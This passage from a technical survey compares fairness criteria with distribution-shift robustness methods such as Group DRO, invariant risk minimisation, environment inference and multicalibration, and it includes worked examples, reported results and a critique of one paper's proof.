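where $L_a$ is the loss of protected group $a$ among people with that label, $\bar L$ is the mean of these losses, and the variance is taken across groups. Minimising it therefore means minimising the balanced average plus a penalty for inequality.

For two groups, the penalty is $\sqrt\rho/2$ times the gap, and the weights are $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac{\sqrt\rho}2$. At $\rho=0$ both groups count equally. At $\rho=1$ the worse-off group has weight 1 and the other has weight 0, so the objective is the same as Group DRO's. When $\rho$ is above 1, the better-off group has a negative weight, and training can improve the objective by making that group's predictions worse.

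If we use the loan models' overall error rates for simplicity, the objective is $13+\sqrt\rho$ for 12/14 and 15 for 15/15, so it is lower for 15/15 once $\rho$ exceeds 4. No set of non-negative weights could produce that ranking, because 15/15 has the higher error in both groups. Negative weights are therefore what allow DRO both to pursue parity beyond the minimax solution and to level down.

Jung and colleagues compared FairDRO with nine other fair-training methods on tabular data, photographs of faces and online comments. They report that FairDRO had the best overall trade-off between accuracy and equality, though another method was more accurate on one set of faces. On COMPAS, the better-off group's weight was briefly negative early in training and then settled, and the accuracy gap between the groups almost vanished. The link to parity is exact only when the loss counts errors. Error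 counts provide no gradient to train on, so FairDRO uses them to set the weights and uses a smooth loss to train the model.

### Groups that change from within

Group DRO guards against changes in the groups' proportions, but it assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same and that the training data represent each group well. Fifty-six photographs can hardly show every way a waterbird might appear on land. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) confirms theoretically that the smallest group limits how well Group DRO generalises.

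One response is to put a second uncertainty set inside each group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) let the group proportions vary freely and each group's distribution move by up to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so smaller groups can move further. They use Wasserstein distance, which roughly measures how much probability moves and how far. A Wasserstein ball around the training examples includes new examples that resemble them, whereas a chi-square ball can only reweight the existing ones.

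Konti and colleagues developed a similar method. At each step, it alters every training example to raise the model's loss, with a penalty on the size of the change, then updates the group weights as in Group DRO, and then updates the model. They tested it on Adult with six groups defined by race and income. All levels of education were equally common in the training data, while the test data kept the real proportions. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with DRO using a single Wasserstein ball around the whole dataset, 56% with Group DRO and 61% with the combined method. Results varied by four to six points between runs, so the advantage over Group DRO is modest. The results show much more clearly that robustness around the population as a whole did not protect the smallest groups.

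## Are invariance across environments and fairness across groups the same condition?

Group DRO lowers the highest loss among the known groups, whatever features the model uses. Invariant learning restricts the features instead. A developer collects data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for features whose relationship with the label is the same in all of them. The developer hopes the relationship will also hold in a hospital that contributed no data. Most fairness criteria likewise require something to be the same in several populations. Replacing the environment $E$ in an invariance condition with the protected attribute $A$ often gives an existing fairness criterion.

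*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) sets out these pairs in a table. Liu and colleagues later compared the formal definitions and sorted dozens of robustness methods by the fairness criterion each one approximates. The table below combines the two accounts. In it, a model $f$ consists of a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which makes a prediction from those features, so $f(x)=w(\Phi(x))$.

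| Requirement | Needs group labels? | Robustness method | Fairness counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average loss in every $e$ | Yes | Risk extrapolation (REx) | Risk parity |
| Lowest possible worst-group loss | Yes | Group DRO | Minimax fairness |
| Lowest possible loss under the worst reweighting of the data | No | DRO | Fairness without demographics |
| Equal $\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X),e]$ in every $e$ | Yes | Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Sufficiency |
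| The same, for environments inferred from the data | No | Environment inference (EIIL) | Sufficiency for unknown groups |
| Equal distribution of predictions in every $e$, given the true label | Yes | Class-conditional matching | Equalised odds |
| Equal distribution of $\Phi(X)$ in every $e$ | Yes | Domain-adversarial networks | Demographic parity |

Creager and colleagues also list multicalibration, which requires accurate scores in a large collection of groups, with no robustness method beside it.

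The two fields apply these conditions to different sets of populations. Fairness researchers usually have data on every group of interest, so they can check whether the condition holds. In robustness research, the condition must also hold in environments that nobody has sampled, and finding that it holds across the training environments is only evidence that it will hold in those.

### Invariant risk minimisation

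Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w}R_e(\tilde w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Under the usual losses, the best classifier outputs the frequency of the label among cases with the same features. A single classifier can therefore be best everywhere only if those frequencies agree:

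$$\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,E=e]=\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,E=e'].$$

This condition becomes sufficiency when $A$ replaces $E$ and a score replaces $\Phi(X)$. It is hard to impose directly, so developers usually add a penalty $\lambda\lVert\nabla_w R_e(w\circ\Phi)\rVert^2$ for each environment. The penalty is zero when no small adjustment of $w$ would lower the loss in that environment.

The standard demonstration uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. They then colour the digits so that colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. In the version Creager and colleagues ran, ordinary training reached 86.3% accuracy on the training data and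 13.8% on the test data. IRM reached 71.1% on the training data and 65.5% on the test data.

Colour violates sufficiency here because, among images whose colour indicates a high digit, 80% have that label in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape satisfies sufficiency because it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments.

If the model in the example also receives the name of the environment, it can satisfy sufficiency without being robust. It can score those images 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, which satisfies sufficiency exactly, but it still relies on colour, so it will be right only about 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training tends to produce such scores when the data reveal group membership, as it did with the census data in *Classification*. Satisfying sufficiency this way may be enough for a fairness researcher who cares about two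 known groups, but it gives no protection against a new environment.

The condition can also hold in one part of a model and not in another. Liu and colleagues describe IRM as extending sufficiency from a score to a whole representation, and note that the final score inherits the property only under a further condition. A score equal to the shared frequency $\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)]$ does inherit it, but a yes-or-no decision based on that score may not. Suppose a bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, and most approved majority applicants score 0.9 while most approved minority applicants score 0.6. The approved applicants in the two groups will repay at different rates, even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups.

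### Equal losses and equal scores

Risk extrapolation (REx) requires the average losses themselves to be equal. Its most common form adds a penalty for their variance:

$$\min_\theta\;\bar R(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R_e(\theta)\big),$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean over environments. With protected groups as environments, this is a penalty for violating risk parity. Like FairDRO, it can level down if the penalty is large enough, and prefer the 15/15 loan model to 12/14.

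Sufficiency and risk parity are easy to confuse because methods for both seek similar behaviour in every environment. Suppose a bank gives every minority applicant a score of 0.5, and half of them repay. It gives each majority applicant a score of 0 or 1 and is always right. The scores satisfy sufficiency, but the error rate is 50% for minority applicants and 0% for majority applicants. *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021) defines fairness as sufficiency but measures it by the variance of the losses, so its results are about risk parity.

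Choraria and colleagues consider environments that have too little in common, such as online forums for different ethnic communities, where some expressions help to identify hate speech in one community but not in others. A method that requires invariance across all the forums may discard these expressions. They propose partial invariance, which divides the environments into sets and requires invariance only within each set.

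They tested this on 24 simulated environments. Each contained two classes of points on a line and lay a fixed distance further along the line than the one before. When the environments overlapped considerably, a single IRM threshold gave similar losses in all of them but a high average loss. Dividing the environments into more sets lowered the average but made the losses less equal. In one setting with little overlap, dividing them into more sets lowered the average and made the losses more equal.

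The remedy is harder to apply when the environments are protected groups, because it requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and lenders often aren't allowed to ask.

### An adversary that guesses the group

Another way to achieve invariance is to train a second model to guess the environment from the representation, and to change the representation until it fails. If $L_Y$ is the loss of the label predictor $w$ and $L_E$ is the loss of the adversary $h$, the objective is

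$$\min_{\Phi,w}\max_h\;L_Y(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda L_E(h\circ\Phi).$$

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the adversary so that it guesses the environment better.
2. Adjust the representation and the label predictor so that the label is easier to predict and the environment is harder to guess.

Domain-adversarial networks learn a representation $\Phi(X)$ from which an adversary cannot predict the environment. If no adversary can do better than chance, $\Phi(X)$ has the same distribution in every environment, and so does any prediction made from it. When the adversary predicts a protected attribute instead, the procedure is called adversarial debiasing and the result is demographic parity. If the adversary is also given the true label, the developer can aim for equalised odds.

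According to Creager and colleagues, early work on fair representations took its independence penalties from domain adaptation, the study of how to adapt a model to a new environment using some examples from it. In this case, the two fields share a condition, an algorithm, and the algorithm's main limitation.

Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the base rates, meaning the true shares of positive cases in two groups. Under demographic parity, the model labels the same share $q$ of each group positive. If it labels 20% of a group positive when 30% are, it must be wrong about at least 10% of that group. In general,

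$$\mathrm{err}_a=P(\hat Y\ne Y\mid A=a)\ge|q-p_a|,\qquad \mathrm{err}_b\ge|q-p_b|,$$

and adding the two gives

$$\mathrm{err}_a+\mathrm{err}_b\;\ge\;|q-p_a|+|q-p_b|\;\ge\;|p_a-p_b|.$$

Suppose that 30% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 10% at another. If a model must flag the same share of patients at both, its two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points. A model that flags 20% is wrong about at least 10% of patients at each hospital. One that flags 30% can be perfect at the first but is wrong about at least 20% of patients at the second. More data or a larger network cannot lower this limit, because it applies even if the model has access to every diagnosis.

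Developers who use domain-adversarial networks often have labels from only one environment. If they have diagnoses from only the first hospital, they may see the error there fall towards zero without noticing that this forces the error at the second to rise to 20%. Creager and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Zhao and others for the weakness of these methods when label frequencies differ. Developers who use adversarial debiasing normally have labels for both groups, so they can at least measure any increase in error.

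Equalised odds avoids this limit because a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds. The corresponding robustness condition is that $P(\Phi(X)\mid Y,E=e)$ is the same in every environment. Liu and colleagues call the setting in which such a representation exists generalised label shift. When $\Phi$ meets this condition, every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds with respect to $E$, including one that only outputs yes or no. Predictive group invariance instead matches the model's outputs directly, within each class, across environments.

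Conflicts between fairness criteria therefore reappear as conflicts between robustness methods. Some methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues aim to equalise both the distribution of $\Phi(X)$ and the label frequencies given $\Phi(X)$. But the overall label frequency in an environment is

$$P(Y=1\mid e)=\sum_h P(Y=1\mid\Phi(X)=h,e)\,P(\Phi(X)=h\mid e).$$

If both factors are the same everywhere, the base rate must also be the same. Therefore, no representation can meet both conditions for the two hospitals, or for two groups of borrowers who repay at different rates.

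### Environments that nobody has labelled

Invariant learning needs environment labels, just as many fairness methods need group labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), the method of Creager and colleagues, tries to find useful environments by examining the mistakes of an ordinary model:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by ordinary training, and freeze it.
2. Give every training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible:
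$$\max_q\;\sum_e\Big\lVert\nabla_w\,\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\circ\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big\rVert.$$
3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM or Group DRO, treating the inferred environments as real ones.

The second step looks for the division of the data that makes the frequency of a label, given the reference model's score, differ most between environments. If the reference model uses only colour in the digit task, the best division puts images whose colour matches their label in one environment and the rest in the other. The frequency of a label given colour then differs by 100 percentage points between environments, compared with 10 for the environments the benchmark supplies. EIIL reached 68.4% accuracy on the test data, against 65.5% for IRM with the original environments. A simpler version of the second step groups examples with similar scores and separates them by their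 true labels. For a very confident reference model, this amounts to separating its mistakes from its correct predictions.

On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Group DRO, which used the true group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6%. EIIL grouped most of the birds with unusual backgrounds into the same inferred environment. This worked best when the reference model was trained for only one pass over the data, probably because networks learn easy features such as backgrounds early.

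CivilComments is a dataset of online comments for toxicity detection, with groups that depend on which identities a comment mentions. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, close to the 69.8% that Group DRO reached with group labels. However, the researchers chose the reference model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and this selected a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same label. Separating its mistakes from its correct predictions therefore separates toxic comments from non-toxic ones. The gain came from Group DRO with the two labels as groups, so it is not evidence that EIIL can discover neglected identities.

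EIIL also made a large difference on Adult-Confounded, an altered version of the Adult income data. In the training data, 94% of men and 6% of women have high incomes, and in the test data the proportions are reversed. Test accuracy was 31.1% with ordinary training, 61.3% with the adversarial reweighting of Lahoti and colleagues, and 78.8% with EIIL. EIIL's scores were also better calibrated. The researchers tried 20 different settings for each method and kept the one that did best on the test data, so the comparison is fair but all the figures are optimistic.

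EIIL fails when the reference model relies on the right feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the share of flipped labels in the digit task. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the reference model used colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape was the better predictor and ordinary training worked well. But EIIL found environments across which shape was unreliable, so the new model learned to ignore shape. When the researchers programmed the reference model to use only colour, EIIL worked whatever the share of flipped labels. Before using EIIL, a developer therefore needs some reason to think that the ordinary model relies on the wrong feature.

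### The protected attribute as a misleading clue

In Adult-Confounded, sex plays the role that colour plays in the digit task, not the role of the environment. Men and women have very different incomes in the training data, so a model that uses sex can give calibrated scores for both and satisfy sufficiency between them, but it will still fail when the relationship between sex and income reverses. EIIL succeeds because the environments it infers differ in how sex relates to income. Using protected groups as the environments would give a different problem with a different solution.

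Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, used the same arrangement to study toxicity classifiers. In their data, about 28% of comments about Black people were labelled toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so a model may learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. They built two training environments in which mentioning an identity matched the toxic label 80% and 90% of the time, and a test environment in which it matched 10% of the time. They repeated this for four identities and trained linear classifiers on numerical summaries of the comments.

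The entries below are for the test environment. The gap is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates between comments that mention the identity and those that do not, so a gap of zero means equalised odds.

| Identity | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, IRM | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 points | 29.8 points |
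| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 points | 32.5 points |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 points | 23.6 points |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 points | 25.0 points |

IRM improved both accuracy and equalised odds for three identities and made little difference for the fourth. Its accuracy remained far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a model that ignored the misleading clue. IRM also lowered accuracy by about three to six points on data like the training data. Adragna and colleagues chose the settings partly by performance in the test environment, which a developer could not do in practice.

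The demographic parity gap shrank for comments about Black people and Muslims, but this is hard to count as progress. In the test environment, 10% of the comments that mention the identity are toxic, compared with 90% of the others. By the base-rate bound, the error rates on the two sets of comments must add up to at least 80 percentage points under exact demographic parity. Because the sets are equally large, a classifier that satisfies exact parity can be at most 60% accurate.

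To check whether IRM relied less on identity, the researchers added an explicit identity marker to the inputs. Accuracy in the test environment fell by 8 to 16 points with ordinary training but by about 2 to 6 points with IRM.

They then asked what IRM was using instead. One way to summarise a comment is to add up numerical codes for its words, which gives longer comments larger totals. Averaging the codes removes the information about length and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. IRM reached 62.3% in the test environment with sums but only 50% with averages, the same as guessing, so the invariant feature was apparently the length of the comment.

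Length does not make a comment toxic, and it would be a poor guide on a platform that limits how much people can write. IRM followed its definition in using length, because length was related to toxicity in the same way in both training environments. But both environments came from the same collection of comments on news articles, so a match between them could not show whether the relationship holds elsewhere. Adragna and colleagues suggest that separate forums might make better environments if they differ enough in what people discuss and how they discuss it.

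### When the training environments are diverse enough

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, state exactly how diverse the training environments must be and prove what follows. Their method accepts a representation $\Phi$ only if two averages,

$$\mathbb E\big[u(\Phi(X))\,Y\mid e\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb E\big[u(\Phi(X))^2\mid e\big],$$

are the same in all training environments for every classifier $u$ that the developer might put on top. It then picks the most accurate model among the representations that pass. The reason for these averages is clear from the squared loss:

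$$\mathbb E\big[(Y-u(\Phi(X)))^2\mid e\big]=\mathbb E[Y^2\mid e]-2\,\mathbb E\big[u(\Phi(X))\,Y\mid e\big]+\mathbb E\big[u(\Phi(X))^2\mid e\big].$$

Only the first term on the right can differ between environments, and the model has no influence on it.

The diversity condition requires that any representation that fails this test somewhere in the world also fail it among the training environments. Comment length would violate the condition if its link with toxicity differed on another website but not in the training data. Li and Zhang prove that, under this condition, the ideal version of FAIRM, with unlimited data, has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments in the class they study. If the permitted classifiers can also represent the true average outcome given the features, FAIRM's scores are calibrated in every environment, including new ones. Neither ordinary training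 nor worst-group training has these guarantees. The diversity condition thus supports both robustness and a form of fairness, but a developer cannot verify it from the training data.

FAIRM has another restriction that matters for protected groups. If $u$ can be a constant, the first average can match across environments only when the mean outcome is the same in all of them. Li and Zhang list equal means as one condition under which a solution exists, and their theory for linear models assumes that the outcome has mean zero in every training environment. If 80% of majority borrowers and 50% of minority borrowers repay, and the classifier can include a constant term, no representation meets FAIRM's requirements.

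The experiments used synthetic data and handwritten digits, with no real protected groups. In one, the brightness of a frame around each image matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 60% in the other. When the match fell to 20% in testing, FAIRM misclassified 1.48% of images and ordinary training 1.53%, a negligible difference. FAIRM helped more in another experiment, where the frame matched the label 90% and 40% of the time, so a bright frame indicated different labels in the two training environments. FAIRM's predictions then did not depend on the frame, and its error rate was 0.98% in every test environment, while that of ordinary training rose from 0.72% to 1.19% as the match weakened.

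### Can one number measure every kind of bias?

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, makes a much stronger claim than the correspondence table. It proposes to measure unfairness, reliance on spurious correlations and sensitivity to subpopulation shift by a single quantity,

$$\mathcal B=I(\hat Y;A\mid Y),$$

the conditional mutual information between the prediction and the attribute, given the true label. This measures how much the attribute reveals about the prediction once we know the label. It is zero exactly when equalised odds holds. The main theorem concerns two problems with the same inputs and labels whose input distributions overlap sufficiently. If $\mathcal B$ differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between them, the theorem says that worst-group accuracy differs by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon/\eta$, where $\eta$ measures the overlap. Equal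 values of $\mathcal B$ should therefore mean equal worst-group accuracy.

A simple example contradicts this. Let the input be a single number $x$ that is 0 or 1, let both labels be equally common, and let the model predict $\hat Y=x$. In one problem $x$ equals the label 90% of the time, and in the other 60%. The attribute $A$ is a coin toss unrelated to anything else. Then $\mathcal B=0$ in both problems, so $\varepsilon=0$. The overlap is

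$$\eta=\min(0.9,0.6)+\min(0.1,0.4)=0.7,$$

well above the 0.2 or so that Mehta gives as the usual minimum. Yet worst-group accuracy is 90% in one problem and 60% in the other. A model can make mistakes equally often in every group at any error rate, and $\mathcal B$ does not record which rate it is.

The proof has two relevant errors. It uses Fano's inequality as an upper bound on the error rate, but the inequality gives a lower bound. It also concludes from similar values of $\mathcal B$ that the two problems have similar loss distributions, which is false in the example.

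The reported experiments do not support the claim either. Mehta lists six pairs of problems in which predicted and observed differences in worst-group accuracy agree closely. For the pair CelebA (celebrity photographs) and CivilComments, the paper gives an observed difference of 5.1 points. But its own table of results for each dataset implies a difference of 10.1 points for ordinary training and 11.7 for each of the three other methods it lists. The paper also says that equivalent problems agree to within three points, yet the observed difference is larger than that in three of the six pairs.

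Another experiment supposedly applies models trained on one problem directly to a different one. A Group DRO model trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA is said to reach 77.8% worst-group accuracy at predicting income on Adult, nearly as good as the 79.1% of a model trained on Adult itself. But a network for photographs takes a grid of pixels as input, whereas Adult contains rows of facts such as age, education and occupation. Mehta doesn't describe how to convert one into the other, and the theorem applies only when both problems have the same inputs. Reusing the training method or its settings on Adult would make sense, but that would mean training a new model, and Mehta says transfer needs no further training.

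## Can calibration across many groups protect against a change of population?

Creager and colleagues listed multicalibration among the fairness criteria but did not pair it with a robustness method. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) had introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to protect groups that a short list of protected attributes would miss. It later turned out to also protect some estimates against a change of population.

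Calibration within a protected group can hide a lot. Suppose half of a bank's minority applicants are certain to repay and half are certain to default, and their credit histories show which is which. A model that scores all of them 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for the group, but it fails the reliable half. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration in every group $S$ in a large collection $\mathcal C$:

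$$\big|\mathbb E[Y-v\mid f(X)=v,\,X\in S]\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal C \text{ and every score } v,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. (The full definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because very few members may share a given score.) The groups can overlap, and they need not involve protected attributes. A collection might contain every sizeable group that four attributes can describe, such as self-employed women over 50 who rent.

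A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, only compares each group's average score with its average outcome. It extends easily from groups to weighting functions $c(x)$, which count some people more than others:

$$\big|\mathbb E[c(X)(Y-f(X))]\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal C.$$

An ordinary group corresponds to a function that is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else.

### Finding and correcting the errors

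The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repairs a model one group at a time:

1. Start with an existing model, or score everyone 0.5.
2. Look for a group in the collection and a score such that, among members with roughly that score, the average outcome differs from the average score by more than $\alpha$.
3. Add the difference to those people's scores, keeping them between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.
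4. Stop when no such group is left.

Correcting one group can upset another that overlaps with it, so it isn't obvious that the loop ever ends. The proof tracks the mean squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities $p$. If the people in step 2 make up a fraction $\beta$ of the population and their scores are too low by $\delta$ on average, the correction reduces that distance by

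$$\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(p-f)^2-(p-f-\delta)^2\big]=\beta\big(2\delta\cdot\delta-\delta^2\big)=\beta\delta^2,$$

where the expectation is over those people. When every score is 0.5, the distance is at most 0.25. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the algorithm only checks sets of people that make up at least 1% of the population, every correction removes at least 0.0001, so there can be at most 2,500 of them. This assumes that the developer knows the averages exactly. With a limited sample, the algorithm may start correcting accidents of the data, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues borrowed techniques from data privacy to prevent this.

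The same calculation explains why multicalibration does not require sacrificing accuracy. Each correction moves the scores closer to the truth on average, and the true probabilities are multicalibrated for any collection of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a developer can make any existing model multicalibrated while raising its mean squared error by less than $6\alpha$.

### From groups to populations

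Suppose again that the bank has 900 majority applicants, 80% of whom repay, and 100 minority applicants, 50% of whom repay. A model that scores everyone 0.77 is calibrated overall, since 77% of applicants repay. If the two groups become equally numerous, only 65% will repay, and the model's average score will be 12 points too high. The algorithm would have changed the scores to 0.80 for majority applicants and 0.50 for minority applicants, which average 0.65 in the new population. The bank would need to know who the new applicants are, but not whether they repay, and it would not have to retrain the model.

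Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, proved a general version. Let $w(x)=p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the function that reweights the old population to look like the new one. If the link between features and outcomes stays the same, then

$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[Y-f(X)]=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\big[w(X)(Y-f(X))\big].$$

The left side is the error of the model's average prediction in the new population. The right side is the quantity that multiaccuracy bounds by $\alpha$ whenever $w$ belongs to the collection. In the example, $w$ is $5/9$ for the majority and 5 for the minority, and the original model's scores are 0.03 too low and 0.27 too high, so the right side is

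$$0.9\times\tfrac59\times0.03+0.1\times5\times(-0.27)=-0.12.$$

The bank could therefore have found the 12-point error in its old data.

If the collection contains only an approximation $c$ to the true $w$, the error is at most $\alpha+\mathbb E_{\text{old}}|w(X)-c(X)|$, because $Y-f(X)$ lies between $-1$ and 1. A richer collection therefore protects against more populations. Suppose half of minority applicants are salaried and 70% of them repay, while the other half are self-employed and 30% of them repay. If the self-employed share rises to 80%, the group's repayment rate falls to 38%, but a model calibrated only for the two original groups will still predict 50%.

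No collection of this kind helps if a recession makes people with unchanged features default more often. The result also fails if the new population includes kinds of people absent from the old one, because $w$ is then undefined.

The guarantee concerns the average prediction, so it differs from the stability that risk parity provides. With scores of 0.80 and 0.50, the bank's mean squared error still rises from 0.169 to 0.205 when the groups become equal in size. But full multicalibration with a rich enough collection keeps the scores themselves calibrated in the new population. The expected squared error for someone with a calibrated score $v$ is $v(1-v)$, so the bank can use the new applicants' scores to calculate the rise before anyone defaults.

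### Comparison with propensity-score weighting

Statisticians usually estimate $w$ directly. They train a model to tell members of the two populations apart, use its output (the propensity score) to weight the old cases, and take the weighted average of their outcomes. This requires a separate weighting model for every new population. Kim and colleagues proved that a single multiaccurate predictor does nearly as well as weighting in every new population, with an extra error of at most $\alpha$ plus the mismatch between the true weights and those in the chosen class.

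The test used two US health surveys, with a model trained on one estimating 15-year mortality in the other. The training survey had twice the proportion of people aged 75 or over, and its mortality was 27.67%, compared with 17.57% in the target survey. The entries below are absolute errors in percentage points.

| Population | No adjustment | One weighting model | Separate weighting for each subgroup | Ordinary random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
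|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 4.14 | 4.00 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75+ | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

The correction in the last column enforced only multiaccuracy, although Kim and colleagues call it multicalibration. It improved on the ordinary forest in 11 of 12 subgroups, all except people aged 75 or over. It also did better than separate weighting in 7 of the 12, even though that method used data from the target survey to build its models. The error for people aged 18 to 24 is large relative to the share of them who died, which was 2.23%.

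A second experiment used online interviews to estimate turnout in the 2014 US midterm election, with artificially exaggerated differences between the populations. When the weights followed a logistic formula, searching for errors with linear regression kept the bias low, but searching with decision trees left considerable error. Searching with decision trees worked well when the weights also came from a decision tree. A developer who chooses the wrong kind of collection can therefore lose much of the protection.

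Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, applied the idea to estimating the effects of medical treatments. They trained a model on a large set of patient records, in which sicker patients may have received different treatments, and corrected it with data from a smaller randomised trial. The correction reduced errors in simulations, including those with large shifts in population.

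### When the link between features and outcomes changes

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, extended the collection to functions $h(x,y)$ that depend on the outcome as well as the features. The condition becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[h(X,Y)(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v\big]=0\quad\text{for every score } v.$$

If $h$ is the ratio $p_e(x,y)/p_{\text{old}}(x,y)$ for an environment $e$, the condition means that the scores are calibrated in $e$. Wu and colleagues proved that requiring this for several environments is equivalent to the condition behind invariant risk minimisation, including in approximate form. A model that meets the condition to within $\alpha$ has a squared error in each environment within $2\sqrt\alpha$ of the lowest achievable there by relabelling its scores. The bound does not show how the model compares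 with one that uses other features.

The extension is also sometimes impossible to satisfy, unlike ordinary multicalibration. Suppose a recession lowers repayment from 80% one year to 60% the next, while the applicants' features stay the same. Any score based on those features has the same average in both years, so it cannot be calibrated in both. A larger collection covers more shifts but may force the model to discard useful features, or leave no acceptable model.

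Wu and colleagues' algorithm takes the people with a given score, uses the functions in the collection to predict their outcomes, trains the model on these predictions as if they were the labels, and repeats. When they predicted income across occupations, the typical error was 0.428, against 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.455 for the best of nine other methods. A model trained on data from the target occupations had an error of 0.332. The advantage was much less certain on the other two tasks. On satellite images, predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with actual poverty in urban or rural areas, whichever had the lower correlation, against 0.48 for ordinary training, each with a margin of about 0.07.

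Theorists of distribution shift have since borrowed from fairness too. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) studies algorithms that must either predict well on new data or report that the data have shifted. Under earlier guarantees, such an algorithm's error could be a multiple of the lowest possible error even when nothing had shifted. Stavropoulos proposes a benchmark called shift multiaccuracy, which leads to tighter guarantees. Developers can minimise it without labels from the new population.

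### The cost in data and computation

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the best possible algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for plain calibration and $\varepsilon^{-7}$ for the guarantee of the original 2017 algorithm. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the data requirement by about 8, 4 and 128 respectively. The number of groups matters much less, because the requirement grows only with its logarithm. If the number of groups is fixed, the rate is $\varepsilon^{-2}$, as for plain calibration.

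The algorithms that first reached the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate produced randomised predictors, which can give different scores to two identical applicants. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) achieves the same rate with deterministic predictors. Many uses need only a condition stronger than multiaccuracy but weaker than multicalibration, and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) shows that this condition takes less data than multicalibration unless the number of groups is enormous.

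Computation can be the harder constraint, because searching the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a general, faster method could also be used to find rules that do slightly better than chance on arbitrarily labelled data, which is a notoriously hard problem.

Practical systems rely on methods that usually work, such as the one in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which Meta uses in hundreds of models. It trains a series of small decision trees on the features and the model's current scores to locate miscalibrated regions automatically. Training stops when performance on held-out data no longer improves. With 1,000 groups, the method took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 5,019 for the original algorithm. In live tests, it beat a standard recalibration method on 24 of 27 models. On a second platform,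 it made some models worse. The researchers traced most of the cases they examined to mistakes in setting up the data, including training and test sets from clearly different populations.

### Does ordinary training already do enough?

Each correction that a multicalibration algorithm makes would lower the model's loss, so a model that minimises its loss has, in a sense, already made them. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a theorem to this effect, though it assumes an idealised training procedure.

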